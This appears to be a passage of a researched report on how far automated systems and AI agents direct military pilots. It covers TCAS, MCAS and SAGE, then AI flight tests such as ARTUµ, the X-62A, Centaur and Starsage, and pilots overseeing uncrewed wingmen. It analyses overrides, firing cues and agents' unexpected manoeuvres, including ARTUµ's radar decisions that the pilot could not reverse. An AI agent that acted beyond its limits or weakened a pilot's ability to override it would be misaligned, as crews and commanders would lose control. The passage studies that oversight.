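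In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory regardless of any contrary instruction from a controller. The rules now do so. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft (ACAS is the generic name for systems such as TCAS). Once a pilot has reported an advisory, ICAO's procedures also bar the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's last instruction.

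In *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a notice from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Drozdowski reports that some crews later made the opposite mistake of ignoring their controllers after only a traffic advisory or a glimpse of another aircraft on the display. Drozdowski reminds them that the controller's instructions apply until TCAS issues a resolution advisory.

Engineers also changed TCAS itself after Überlingen. In theory, the system could have reversed its instructions once the Tupolev descended, and told the Boeing to climb. But the two aircraft went down almost together, and EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that version 7.0 would not reverse an advisory while converging aircraft remained within 100 feet of each other in altitude. Version 7.1 corrected the flaw, and EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists version 7.0 as obsolete. Even with a rule requiring pilots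 to follow TCAS, the software still had to handle cases where one of them did not.

### Limits on what the pilot can make the aircraft do

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On aircraft with electronic controls, computers can stop the pilot from leaving it. Airbus generally builds hard limits. In normal operation, an A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees, even if the pilot holds the stick fully to one side. Boeing has generally preferred limits that pilots can override. On a 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn as the bank passes 35 degrees, but a pilot who uses enough force can bank more steeply.

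A hard limit helps a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. He can pull the stick all the way back without working out how much will stall the aircraft, and the computer will give him nearly all the climb the wings can produce. A limit the pilot can override helps in an emergency the designers did not foresee, when damaging the aircraft may be better than hitting something, but it relies on a frightened pilot to judge how far to go.

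Both kinds depend on correct sensor readings. An Airbus drops some of its hard limits when its computers no longer have reliable data, which gives the pilot more freedom but also removes protection he may be used to. MCAS, the nose-lowering function on the Boeing 737 MAX, had no such safeguard. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so false readings from a single sensor set it off on both the Lion Air and the Ethiopian Airlines flights.

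Boeing had not described MCAS in the manuals it gave airline pilots before the first accident, so the Lion Air crew had to counter a system they did not know existed. Boeing and the regulators had issued warnings by the time of the Ethiopian flight, but that crew still could not recover. A pilot can resist a known limit far more easily than a force he cannot explain, but that knowledge may not be enough when he is flying low and several alarms are sounding.

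The redesign, which the American regulator approved in 2020, made MCAS much weaker. It now compares both sensors and stays inactive when they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilot can counter by pulling on the control column.

### Interceptors steered from the ground

Before AI, air defence networks were the most widespread automated systems for directing fighter pilots. In the United States, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) linked radars to large computers in buildings called direction centres. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a manual for a related air defence system, dates SAGE's first operational elements to mid-1958. According to *The Integration of Air Traffic Control and Air Defense* (1959), the centres received coded radar data automatically and passed coded data to radio links that could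 reach aircraft.

In a forum thread started by MOW (2009), a former avionics technician describes how this worked on the F-106, an American interceptor. In a mode called close control, SAGE sent the aircraft a speed, altitude and heading. The automatic flight control system could fly the altitude and heading, but the pilot had to set the throttle himself. In modified close control, SAGE also sent the target's position, and the aircraft's own computer, the MA-1, chose the tactics and calculated the steering.

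The pilot had more say in some control modes than in others. In modified close control, a cockpit switch with positions for maximum range and minimum time affected how the MA-1 approached and attacked the target. The switch had no effect in close control, because the computer on the ground did the calculations.

Near the target, the pilot had to lock the radar onto it. Guidance from the ground then stopped, and the MA-1 ran the attack and the firing sequence. The pilot selected and armed the weapon and pulled the trigger, but a contributor to another forum thread, *Automatic Flight Control System*, recalls that in most modes the trigger only gave the computer permission to fire, leaving it to choose the exact moment. A discussion involving Diamondback (2012) also mentions a device that cut off the computer's steering if it pulled the aircraft too hard.

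Enthusiasts often make stronger claims. *Flight Controls, MA-1, SAGE*, a page on the site F-106 Delta Dart, claims that a computer could fly the aircraft for most of its mission and that the pilot was needed only for take-off, landing or a malfunction. The former technician called a similar passage "a bit of a stretch", because the pilot still controlled the throttle, radar lock and trigger. These accounts are recollections and may confuse what the equipment could do with what squadrons did every day.

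The Soviet Union had similar systems. *Command and Control Soviet Style*, a forum summary of the Vozdukh-1 air defence system, lists automated fighter guidance among the system's tasks. A former American signals-intelligence operator recalls in MOW's thread that the Soviets were guiding MiG-21s in the mid-1960s with a system roughly equivalent to SAGE. The *MiG-25PD Flight and Combat Employment Training Manual* says that the automatic flight control system on that later aircraft was coupled to both the weapons controls and the guidance equipment. A text posted by overscan in *Soviet GCI Command & Datalinks* describes a Su-27SK fighter that received guidance from up to 400 km away and reported its remaining fuel to the ground over the link.

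Pstygo (1975), a Soviet aviation general whose article the CIA translated, wanted fighters and ground-based missiles in a single centrally controlled system, partly to protect fighters that flew over their own side's missile batteries. A pilot could not see from his cockpit where all those batteries were or what they were about to shoot at.

#### What ground control did to initiative

American officers often said that tight control had left Soviet pilots unable to think for themselves. *Initiative in Soviet Air Force Tactics and Decision Making* (Johnson, 1986), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, tested that belief by measuring how strongly the Soviet Air Force's official journal emphasised initiative from 1957 to 1984. Johnson defined initiative as a pilot's freedom to choose his tactics, or invent new ones, as the fight changed.

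The emphasis fell during the 1960s, as radar, missiles and command systems improved. It began to recover in the mid-1970s, partly because veterans of the Second World War campaigned for more realistic training, and seemed to fall again in 1983 and 1984. In 1976 General Pavlov asked in print whether new equipment had made a frontline soldier's creative approach obsolete. By 1982 articles were urging that either pilot in a pair be ready to lead the attack.

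Johnson concluded that Soviet pilots had initiative, though much less than in the war. His examples show how commanders discouraged it. One pilot won a practice dogfight but received two weeks' probation for overstressing his aircraft. Another disconnected his flight recorder to fly lower than permitted, and his superiors punished him to deter others.

These cases also show that ground guidance cannot account for all of the decline in initiative. Flight recorders, strict safety rules, rehearsed manoeuvres and a doctrine of detailed planning all restricted pilots, most of whom had no combat experience to set against their training. Johnson's measure has a further weakness, because a military journal may publish the most praise for initiative when commanders see too little of it. His evidence makes it plausible that centralised control weakened initiative, but cannot show how much of the decline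 came from machines. The recollections of the F-106 describe its equipment but do not establish whether SAGE had the same effect on American pilots.

### What made these arrangements acceptable or dangerous

The systems differ in how long the machine's authority lasts, how well the pilot knows its limits and what he can do to resist it.

| System | Task | Duration | What the pilot knows | What the pilot can do |
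|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Avoid the ground | Seconds | The display shows a recovery approaching | Override it or switch it off |
| TCAS | Avoid another aircraft | Usually under a minute | A spoken instruction marks the start | Refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft |
| Hard envelope limits | Prevent unsafe angles and loads | The whole flight | The limits are in the manuals | Nothing in normal operation |
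| Original MCAS | Lower the nose | Repeatedly, while the sensor reads high | Nothing, before the first accident | Counter each movement or cut power to the tail's motor |
| SAGE close control | Steer an interceptor to its target | Much of the interception | Instruments show the steering commands | Set the throttle, lock the radar and withhold fire |

MCAS was unsafe despite having one of the narrowest tasks, so a narrow task is not enough to make a machine safe. Brief interventions disrupt a pilot's plans less, but hard envelope limits show that pilots can also accept permanent restrictions if they know them and can choose their own course within them.

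The value of an override depends on whether the pilot has information the machine lacks. An unconscious F-16 pilot has none, and the Tupolev crew had too little to overrule TCAS safely. The 737 MAX pilots could tell that the nose was going down when it should not, and they needed an override that would stop the system permanently without leaving the aircraft badly out of trim.

SAGE is the closest precedent for an AI co-pilot that directs a whole engagement, because its guidance lasted for minutes and affected tactics. But SAGE was part of a network under human officers, and its main task in the F-106 was to bring the pilot within reach of a target. An AI agent that also chose when to turn away and when to shoot would have a much broader task. The pilot would also find it harder to judge its instructions than to judge whether the jet was about to hit the ground.

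## Flight tests in which an AI agent directed the aircraft or the pilot

Since 2020, test teams in the United States and Sweden have given AI agents parts of that broader task. The agents have divided up a spy plane's radar time, flown dogfights, dodged simulated missiles and signalled a pilot to fire. Most of the people aboard were test pilots or students at a test pilot school, so the results are weak evidence of how an ordinary squadron pilot would react.

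| Test | What the agent controlled | What the pilot or crew did | Could they override it? | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTUµ on a U-2, December 2020 | The radar | Flew, and watched for hostile aircraft | Not on the use of the radar | The missile strike and the enemy |
| X-62A dogfights, from September 2023 | The flight path | Monitored, while human operators locked onto the target | Yes | The weapons |
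| Have Remy on the X-62A, late 2025 | The flight path | Chose the agent and scenario, then monitored | Yes | The incoming missile |
| HAVE HEAT on the X-62A, April 2026 | The flight path and the lock on the target | Not reported | Not reported | Neither the target nor the sensor data |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | The flight path | Took off, then monitored | Yes, with a switch | Not reported |
| Centaur on a Gripen E, May and June 2025 | The flight path and the signal to fire | Switched the agent on and fired | Yes, by taking back control | The missiles |
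| Starsage, August 2025 | Nothing aboard the jets | Flew, and asked for reports | Yes, by asking for a human | The sensor feed |

### Radar time on a U-2

On 15 December 2020, a U-2 flew from Beale Air Force Base in California with the AI agent ARTUµ aboard. Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, wrote in *Popular Mechanics* that the agent was "the mission commander, the final decision authority on the human-machine team" (quoted in The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time*). He also wrote that the pilot had no override, according to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020).

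The U.S. Air Force's official release, *AI Copilot*, describes a smaller role for ARTUµ. The pilot, a major identified only by the callsign Vudu, flew the aircraft throughout. The scenario was a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike. ARTUµ searched for enemy missile launchers while Vudu watched for hostile aircraft. Both searches needed the same radar, and ARTUµ decided which search used it when they conflicted.

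The agent learned to make that choice by playing a game. Kahn (2020) reports in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* that the Air Force adapted MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that can master games without knowing the rules in advance. ARTUµ scored points for finding targets and lost points if the enemy shot down the U-2. Kahn does not give the point values, but an example with invented values shows how much they matter.

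Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finding a launcher and loses 10 if the aircraft is lost. A sweep of the ground has a 30 percent chance of finding a launcher, so it is worth 0.3 points on average. A sweep of the sky lowers the chance of losing the aircraft by 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 points, so the agent should sweep the ground. If its developers had set the loss at 20 points, the sweep of the sky would be worth 0.4 points, and the agent should sweep the sky instead. Under such a scheme, the developers decide before takeoff how much the pilot's safety counts.

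The design gave ARTUµ complete control of the radar and switched off its access to the U-2's other systems, an arrangement Roper compared to a breaker box. Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* notes that this also cut the agent off from the passive receivers that are often used to aim the radar. The restriction may have made ARTUµ less effective, but the Air Force cared more about winning the pilot's trust. Vudu called the agent's role "very narrow" and said he was mostly still "very much the pilot in command".

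The two official accounts are hard to reconcile on what ARTUµ controlled. The Air Force release also made it responsible for "tactical navigation", but Vudu was flying and Roper described the agent as having access only to the radar. The release does not explain the term, but the agent may have proposed where to go and Vudu flown there. If so, ARTUµ directed the pilot as well as controlling a sensor.

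An Air Force spokesman told the *Washington Post* that the designers deliberately left out an override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment", Kahn reports. His remark does not make clear whether Vudu could have switched ARTUµ off altogether. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, objected that the reconnaissance in the exercise helped select targets for a missile strike, which he considered only a small step from letting software direct lethal action.

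ARTUµ therefore commanded much less than Roper's title suggests. A Navy mission commander can redirect the whole aircraft and is accountable for the result. ARTUµ decided how to allocate radar time, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was accountable to anyone. But some of its decisions affected the pilot's safety, and he could not reverse them individually.

The AI also faced an easy opponent. The U.S. Air Force's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (2020) describes the opponent as another computer algorithm and adds that Roper had set the challenge only two months earlier. Aviation Week points out that a real adversary would try to fool the software. Roper accepted this weakness and gave it as a reason the Air Force was not ready for fully autonomous aircraft. He said human pilots provided extra assurance.

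### Dogfights in the X-62A

After the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, DARPA moved its agents to a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. In December 2022, AI flew it for more than 17 hours across 12 test scenarios, including dogfights against simulated opponents, according to The Debrief. Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet* quotes DARPA official Hefron, who said his team found no major problems but saw differences from the simulations.

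In September 2023, the X-62A flew its first dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. A safety pilot sat in the X-62A in case the AI agent failed. A spokesman for the test wing later said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that the AI flew the aircraft but human operators locked onto the targets. The agents had to outmanoeuvre a known opponent, but they did not have to find the other aircraft or decide whether it was an enemy, which are also parts of a fighter pilot's job.

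Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the front seat for another fight in May 2024. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, Copp (2024) describes a flight of about an hour at more than 550 miles an hour, with turns at 5 g and the two jets passing within 1,000 feet of each other. Afterwards, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but that humans would always oversee their use.

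Kendall took the flight partly to show public confidence in the AI. The flight could not test the decision he said he would trust the AI to make, because an agent that wins a turning fight can still shoot at the wrong aircraft. Copp also reports that some versions of the AI were beating human pilots after about two dozen flights, but does not give the scores.

### Dodging missiles with students aboard

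The clearest account of what it is like to ride with an agent comes from Have Remy, a 2025 project at the Air Force Test Pilot School. Students and Lockheed Martin engineers built agents whose only task was to manoeuvre the X-62A away from an incoming missile. *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance*, an article in the trade publication Defense Daily, compared the project with Auto GCAS because both are meant to save an aircraft when the pilot might not.

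Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations that varied at random, according to Aerospace America. If every simulated jet responded to the controls in the same way, an agent could learn a manoeuvre that worked only for that jet. The engineers hoped to vary the simulations widely enough to cover the behaviour of the real aircraft.

The best agents moved on to more realistic simulations, and students sat in a simulator cockpit to watch the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. The team chose at least five agents for about six live flights in the autumn of 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, the individual trials within a test flight.

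On each flight, a crew of two took off manually, selected an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet and tried to evade a simulated missile. The crew took back the controls once the agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. They could then set up another run with a different agent.

Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling towards the ground, or weaving from side to side. But Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that the agents sometimes did things pilots did not recognise as missile evasion. On one flight, an agent turned left by banking right, so that the jet's belly faced left, and then pushing the nose towards the belly, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

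Pilots normally bank into a turn and pull, because the human body tolerates far more force pressing it into the seat than lifting it out. A simulated agent has no body, so it will avoid manoeuvres that lift the pilot out of the seat only if its designers penalise or forbid them. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer who rode in the front seat, called one of the flights "extremely nauseating". A pilot that nauseated can still override the agent, but he is in a poor state to judge whether he should.

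Test pilots liked the Auto GCAS recovery partly because it was the manoeuvre they had been trained to fly, so they could tell at once whether it was going well. A Have Remy crew had no such standard for judging an unfamiliar turn, so they could not tell at once whether the agent had found a better way to escape or had learned something useless from the simulator.

The project also did not establish how good the agents were at escaping. Some scenarios gave them no chance of survival, and the participants stressed that they were testing whether behaviour learned in simulation carried over to a real jet, which they agreed it did. Lockheed Martin also reported that its engineers could correct an agent and send the new version to the aircraft within hours. A pilot could therefore find that an agent's behaviour changes from one day to the next.

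### Newer American tests

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School finished another X-62A project, HAVE HEAT, in which the agent took over a job that human operators had done in the earlier dogfights. Kohler explains in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the agent used live data from an infrared sensor, which detects the heat of other aircraft, to steer the X-62A towards an airborne target. The agent itself also locked onto the target.

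In a separate release, Lockheed Martin put the total at 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The company did not say how many intercepts were attempted, so a success rate cannot be calculated from this figure. In a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the school tested stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Such rules could prevent some of the more uncomfortable surprises of Have Remy if the limits accounted for what the crew can tolerate.

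There is only one X-62A, so the Air Force and DARPA have also converted six ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) reports that the first flights, in June 2026, tested the modified jets themselves, and that an AI agent took control of one in the air in July. Svan (2026) reports that the pilot handled the take-off and stayed ready to take over while the AI flew most of the flight.

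According to DARPA (2026), the added equipment lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a single switch and leaves the jet's core software unchanged. Engineers also tested the system in a simulator to make sure that no AI command could push the jet past its limits. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* adds that engineers were examining how to keep aggressive manoeuvres within what the pilot's body can stand.

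The July flights tested equipment more than combat skill. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the DARPA programme manager, said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform in the confusion of real war and how far anyone could trust it there. DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets to test agents in beyond-visual-range fights involving several aircraft, partly to prepare pilots to direct uncrewed jets.

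### Centaur and the choice of the word "command"

In the American tests, the pilot mostly watched the agent fly. Saab and Helsing tested the AI agent Centaur in a Gripen E on three flights over the Baltic between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The pilot in these tests also acted on signals from Centaur. In the third flight, Centaur fought a Gripen D, an older two-seat version flown by humans, from different starting distances, speeds and angles.

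A radar aircraft gave both Gripens extra data about the opponent. TWZ reported that the team switched off this data in some of the fights to see whether Centaur could cope with only the Gripen's own sensors. Without the data, a pilot also couldn't check Centaur's signal against what the radar aircraft reports. He and Centaur would depend on the same sensors, and a false reading could mislead them both.

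Descriptions of Centaur's signal to fire imply different jobs for the pilot. Helsing called it a command, Saab called it a cue, and Sprenger, who covered the companies' briefing for Defense News, described Centaur as "recommending missile shots".

A pilot might spend four seconds after the signal appears checking that the target is really an enemy, and lose the shot because the target turns away. He is slow to obey if the signal is a command, but doing his job if it is a recommendation. A team that scored the test by missed shots would count his caution as a failure in both cases.

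Suppose the pilot fires at once and the target turns out to be friendly. Investigators would ask why he did not check, and if the signal was a command rather than a recommendation, they would also have to ask who gave the software the right to issue it. The term "cue" is less clear about the signal's authority. Many fighters already display a shoot cue when a target comes within a missile's calculated range, and pilots treat it as information about timing. But if a pilot agreed before take-off to fire on every cue, the cue would work as a command.

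Even if the Gripen pilot was free to decline a shot, he had little choice over which shot to take, because Centaur had already positioned and pointed the jet. To set up a different one, he would have had to take back the flying.

Saab also presents the agent as a way to relieve the pilot. Johan Segertoft, who heads its Gripen business, told reporters that it would free up "brain power" for other things, and Jennings, in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, describes the tests as part of a wider effort to reduce pilots' workload. That benefit conflicts with checking each cue carefully. A pilot who uses his spare attention to follow the rest of the battle will know less about the shot when the cue arrives, but following every move Centaur makes so that he can judge the cue would leave him little spare attention.

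Helsing claimed that Centaur had "human-level capabilities". Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with the agent, said that a human pilot could no longer count on beating an opponent supported by AI. Neither gave a score from the Gripen fights to support the claim.

Saab planned more flights for the rest of 2025, possibly followed by a simulated fight between two AI-equipped Gripens and two crewed opponents. Neither company appears to have published results from the later flights.

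### An AI in the air battle manager's place

In August 2025, the U.S. Air Force and Navy tested an AI as an air battle manager, the officer who guides pilots from outside the cockpit. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* is the original report, and Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) summarizes it in a few sentences. Fox News names only one source, Shubhi Mishra, the chief executive of Raft, which makes the software. The Air Force and Navy do not appear to have published their own account.

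Pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s used software called Starsage during a joint exercise. They first checked in and confirmed that they were following the mission plan. Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and a simulated sensor feed, then announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission to proceed.

Later, the pilots asked Starsage to assess the threat, and it gave them a "picture call", a short description of where enemy aircraft are and how they are grouped. It reported a single group of five aircraft, which it called "heavy", the standard term for a group of three or more. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and the pilots could tell Starsage to call that person when they wanted human direction.

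The pilots were hardly taking directions in these exchanges. Starsage gave them a headcount and a picture of the enemy, and the report does not describe it assigning a target or sending a pilot anywhere. Semafor's text is more accurate when it says that pilots "consulted" the system. The pilots still decided how to respond to the enemy, but a picture call can greatly influence a fight because a pilot who hears of one group will not plan for two.

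Mishra also said that one human battle manager helps several pilots, whereas each pilot can have an agent "at the beck and call" of that pilot alone. This could mean quicker answers, and she claimed that decisions that had taken minutes now took seconds. But a battle manager also pairs shooters with targets across a whole force. If each pilot's agent gave advice without coordinating with the others, two pilots might attack the same aircraft and leave another unengaged.

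Mishra also argued that the technology would have prevented the 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington. Fox News notes that, according to investigators, the helicopter's crew did not hear the instruction to pass behind the airliner because another radio transmission blocked it. Faster software would not have solved that problem if it had to send its instructions over the same busy frequency.

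Raft, the company that makes Starsage, also says that in an earlier exercise the software worked with two Air Force control units, one on Guam and one in Nevada, and answered a live request from a human crew member.

### Whether any pilot refused

The published accounts of the Gripen flights do not mention how many times Centaur signalled the pilot to fire, or whether the pilot ever declined. The Starsage report gives no count of how often pilots doubted an answer or asked for the human battle manager. Without these figures, nobody outside the teams can tell whether the pilots were judging the software's output or just accepting it.

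A handful of flights could not establish how often pilots would refuse cues, even if every pilot accepted every cue. Suppose Centaur gave 12 cues and the pilot fired each time. A pilot who normally refuses 22 percent of cues would still have about a 5 percent chance of accepting 12 in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Twelve acceptances could therefore come from a pilot who hardly ever refuses or, less plausibly, from one who refuses about one cue in five.

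The team would also learn little from the number of refusals unless it knew which cues were bad. Suppose an agent gives 100 cues, 10 of them mistaken, and two pilots each refuse 10. The first refuses at random and stops one mistaken shot on average. The second stops eight, which makes the team much safer even though the number of refusals is the same.

To tell these pilots apart, testers would have to mix false cues with the real ones without telling the pilot which were which. They could do this at little risk with simulated missiles. They could also record the time between each cue and the pilot's response, to see whether he had time to assess the target. A second group of pilots could receive the same cues from a human weapon systems officer, to show whether pilots check a machine more or less carefully than they check a colleague.

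## Pilots in charge of uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is now buying collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), which reverse the roles of the Gripen test. A CCA is an uncrewed jet that fights alongside crewed fighters. An AI agent controls the jet, and a pilot in a nearby fighter sets its tasks, much as a flight lead does for a wingman. Air Force officials call this pilot the "quarterback", after the player who runs the attack in American football.

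Two uncrewed wingman designs are in production, the FQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44A Fury from Anduril. Test versions are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. Australia has experimented with pairing crewed aircraft with Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, and Losey (2022) noted in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* that the US Air Force was interested in the results.

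The pilot is formally in charge of the uncrewed aircraft, but his actual control depends on having enough time and information to lead several of them while flying and fighting in his own jet.

### The planned fleet

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both designs in June 2026. It plans for more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a target in September of at least 500 in service by 2032.

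The same speech included a second figure of 1,000, which is easy to confuse with the size of the eventual CCA fleet. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* explains that this figure combines 500 CCAs with 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, a cheaper type meant to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper drone. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027 and about $1.37 billion for research and development. Congress had not yet approved either sum when Meink spoke.

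The Air Force is buying the software separately from the jets. Six companies may compete to supply it, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned set of technical standards should let any of these companies' software run on either aircraft. Feedback from operators will help determine how much of the licence fee a supplier receives, so pilots will have some influence over the agents they lead. But a change of supplier could make a familiar Fury behave differently.

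### How an order reaches the drone

The clearest published description of the equipment comes from a test over Nevada in October 2025. An F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics drone that often stands in for a CCA. He might, for example, have wanted it to patrol a box of airspace to the north.

The pilot would enter the order on a tablet in the cockpit. According to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*, the F-22 had been fitted with a computer that could run outside companies' software, and both aircraft carried a new datalink radio. The order would go from the tablet through that computer and over the datalink to the agent aboard the drone.

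The agent would then have to translate "patrol this box" into specific maneuvers. The order sets the boundaries and perhaps an altitude and speed, but doesn't specify which way to turn at each edge. The agent chooses a turn and sends it to the equipment that flies the aircraft. In a Lockheed Martin test with L-29 training jets, for example, the AI sent its commands directly to the jets' autopilots, TWZ reported. A human battle manager in another aircraft gave the AI its orders by touchscreen, and the AI-flown jets fought two mock enemies with simulated sensors and weapons.

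The published accounts contain much less about what the drone sends back to the pilot. FlightGlobal writes that the F-22 pilot used the tablet to "oversee" the MQ-20 as well as direct it, so the drone must have sent back some information. To lead a drone, a pilot would need to know at least whether it had accepted the order, where it was and what it would do next. If he didn't know its next move, he would learn about a bad turn only after it had begun.

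Some orders leave the agent far more to work out than others. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that, in a later test, an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 to change waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements. A waypoint is just a point on a map, but an engagement requires the agent to choose its own path, speed and timing against a moving opponent. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air* quotes David Alexander, General Atomics' aircraft president, as saying that the software used the drone's own sensors "to make independent decisions" in that test.

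Frequent orders are also difficult to give from an F-22. Its pilots strictly limit their radio and radar emissions, which can reveal a stealth aircraft. FlightGlobal notes that these limits have long hampered communication even between F-22s and other crewed aircraft. A pilot who wants to transmit less will have to give broader orders, which leave more decisions to the agent.

### The October 2026 test

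In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a CCA in flight, this time one of the designs the Air Force is buying. ExecutiveGov reports that he sent broad instructions to a single YFQ-44A, whose software worked out how to follow them. The drone's manoeuvres were real, but the combat tasks were simulated.

The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks the drone performed, or whose software it used, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the software had to solve a hard tactical problem or only fly a familiar pattern. The test showed that an F-22 pilot's order can reach a YFQ-44A and produce a manoeuvre. It used only one drone, so it could not show how a pilot divides his attention among several.

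In an earlier test, in July, a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human may decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White said such tests confirm that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

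Whether both statements can be true depends on how wide the parameters are. A pilot might authorise the agent to fire one missile, within the next 20 seconds, at one aircraft he has identified. The agent would then choose the exact moment, as the F-106's computer did after the pilot pulled the trigger. If he authorised shots at any hostile aircraft in a 50-kilometre box for the next 20 minutes, he would have made a decision about weapons, but the agent would choose the targets. The release does not give the parameters used in July.

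### Telling a clever move from a fault

Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) describes flight tests of the uncrewed YFQ-42A in the autumn of 2025, when his job was to override the agent if necessary. He writes that with one keystroke he went from being the pilot to "something like a dog handler".

The agent's first task was to hold an altitude and airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area on a map. This was simple enough that an ordinary autopilot could have done it by following fixed rules. But the agent made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, and he ordered the jet onto a heading the team had already planned, to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a collision.

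Search was following the usual practice of test pilots, who treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction and stop it. That works for conventional software, which should do only what its programmers intended. But an agent is useful partly because it can find solutions its operator has not thought of. An operator who cancels everything he does not understand will cancel those solutions as well as the faults.

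Cancelling an agent's surprising moves can still be the right choice if faults do enough harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes ten such moves during a mission, seven of them improvements and three of them faults. A pilot who cancels all ten avoids three faults and gives up seven improvements. He is better off only if a fault does more than 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3, times as much harm as an improvement does good. On a test flight, an improved turn gains almost nothing and a fault could cause a collision, so Search was right to step in. In combat, an unexpected turn might draw a missile away from the pilot, and a habit of cancelling such turns could get him killed.

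#### The proposed agent manual

Search wants the Air Force to write a manual for commanding agents, separate from the manuals for each aircraft. Air Combat Command, which trains and equips the service's fighter units, has drafted three volumes on operating CCAs. Search, who has reviewed them, writes that no existing guidance teaches operators to judge whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken". Such guidance is becoming a practical need. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise in which an operational unit, working alongside the testers, flew YFQ-44A sorties to refine its procedures for deploying and sustaining the jets.

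The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a person. Search gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot would hardly notice the change, but an agent might start cutting across the corner to cover more ground. An agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission in another rectangle than to the same mission in an irregular shape.

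The manual would also replace intuition with probabilities. Simulators would map how reliably the agent performs each task under different conditions, and the operator would compare those conditions with the day's mission. Finally, the manual would treat a task as harder when the operator had little time to give orders. For instance, patrolling would be low-risk under a controller on a tanker but higher-risk under a fighter pilot chasing an enemy.

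Search rejects some easier solutions. Adding a line to the existing manuals telling crews to expect the unexpected would be too vague to help, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is too general for this level of detail.

His manual would improve a pilot's expectations before take-off, but it would help less in judging a particular turn by the agent. Even if seven in ten of the agent's surprising moves are improvements, the pilot still does not know whether this turn is one of them. He would need further evidence, such as a message that the agent is turning to avoid a missile the pilot has not seen.

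The probabilities would also go out of date. Search himself warns that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data could still make a mistake because of a bug in the latest update. If an update changed the split in the example from seven good surprises and three faults to five of each, cancelling them all would be the better choice whenever a fault did more harm than an improvement did good. The Air Force would therefore need to measure the probabilities again for each version of each supplier's software before pilots could rely on them. Even then, an enemy would have good reason to create conditions that the simulators had left out.

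### How many drones one pilot can lead

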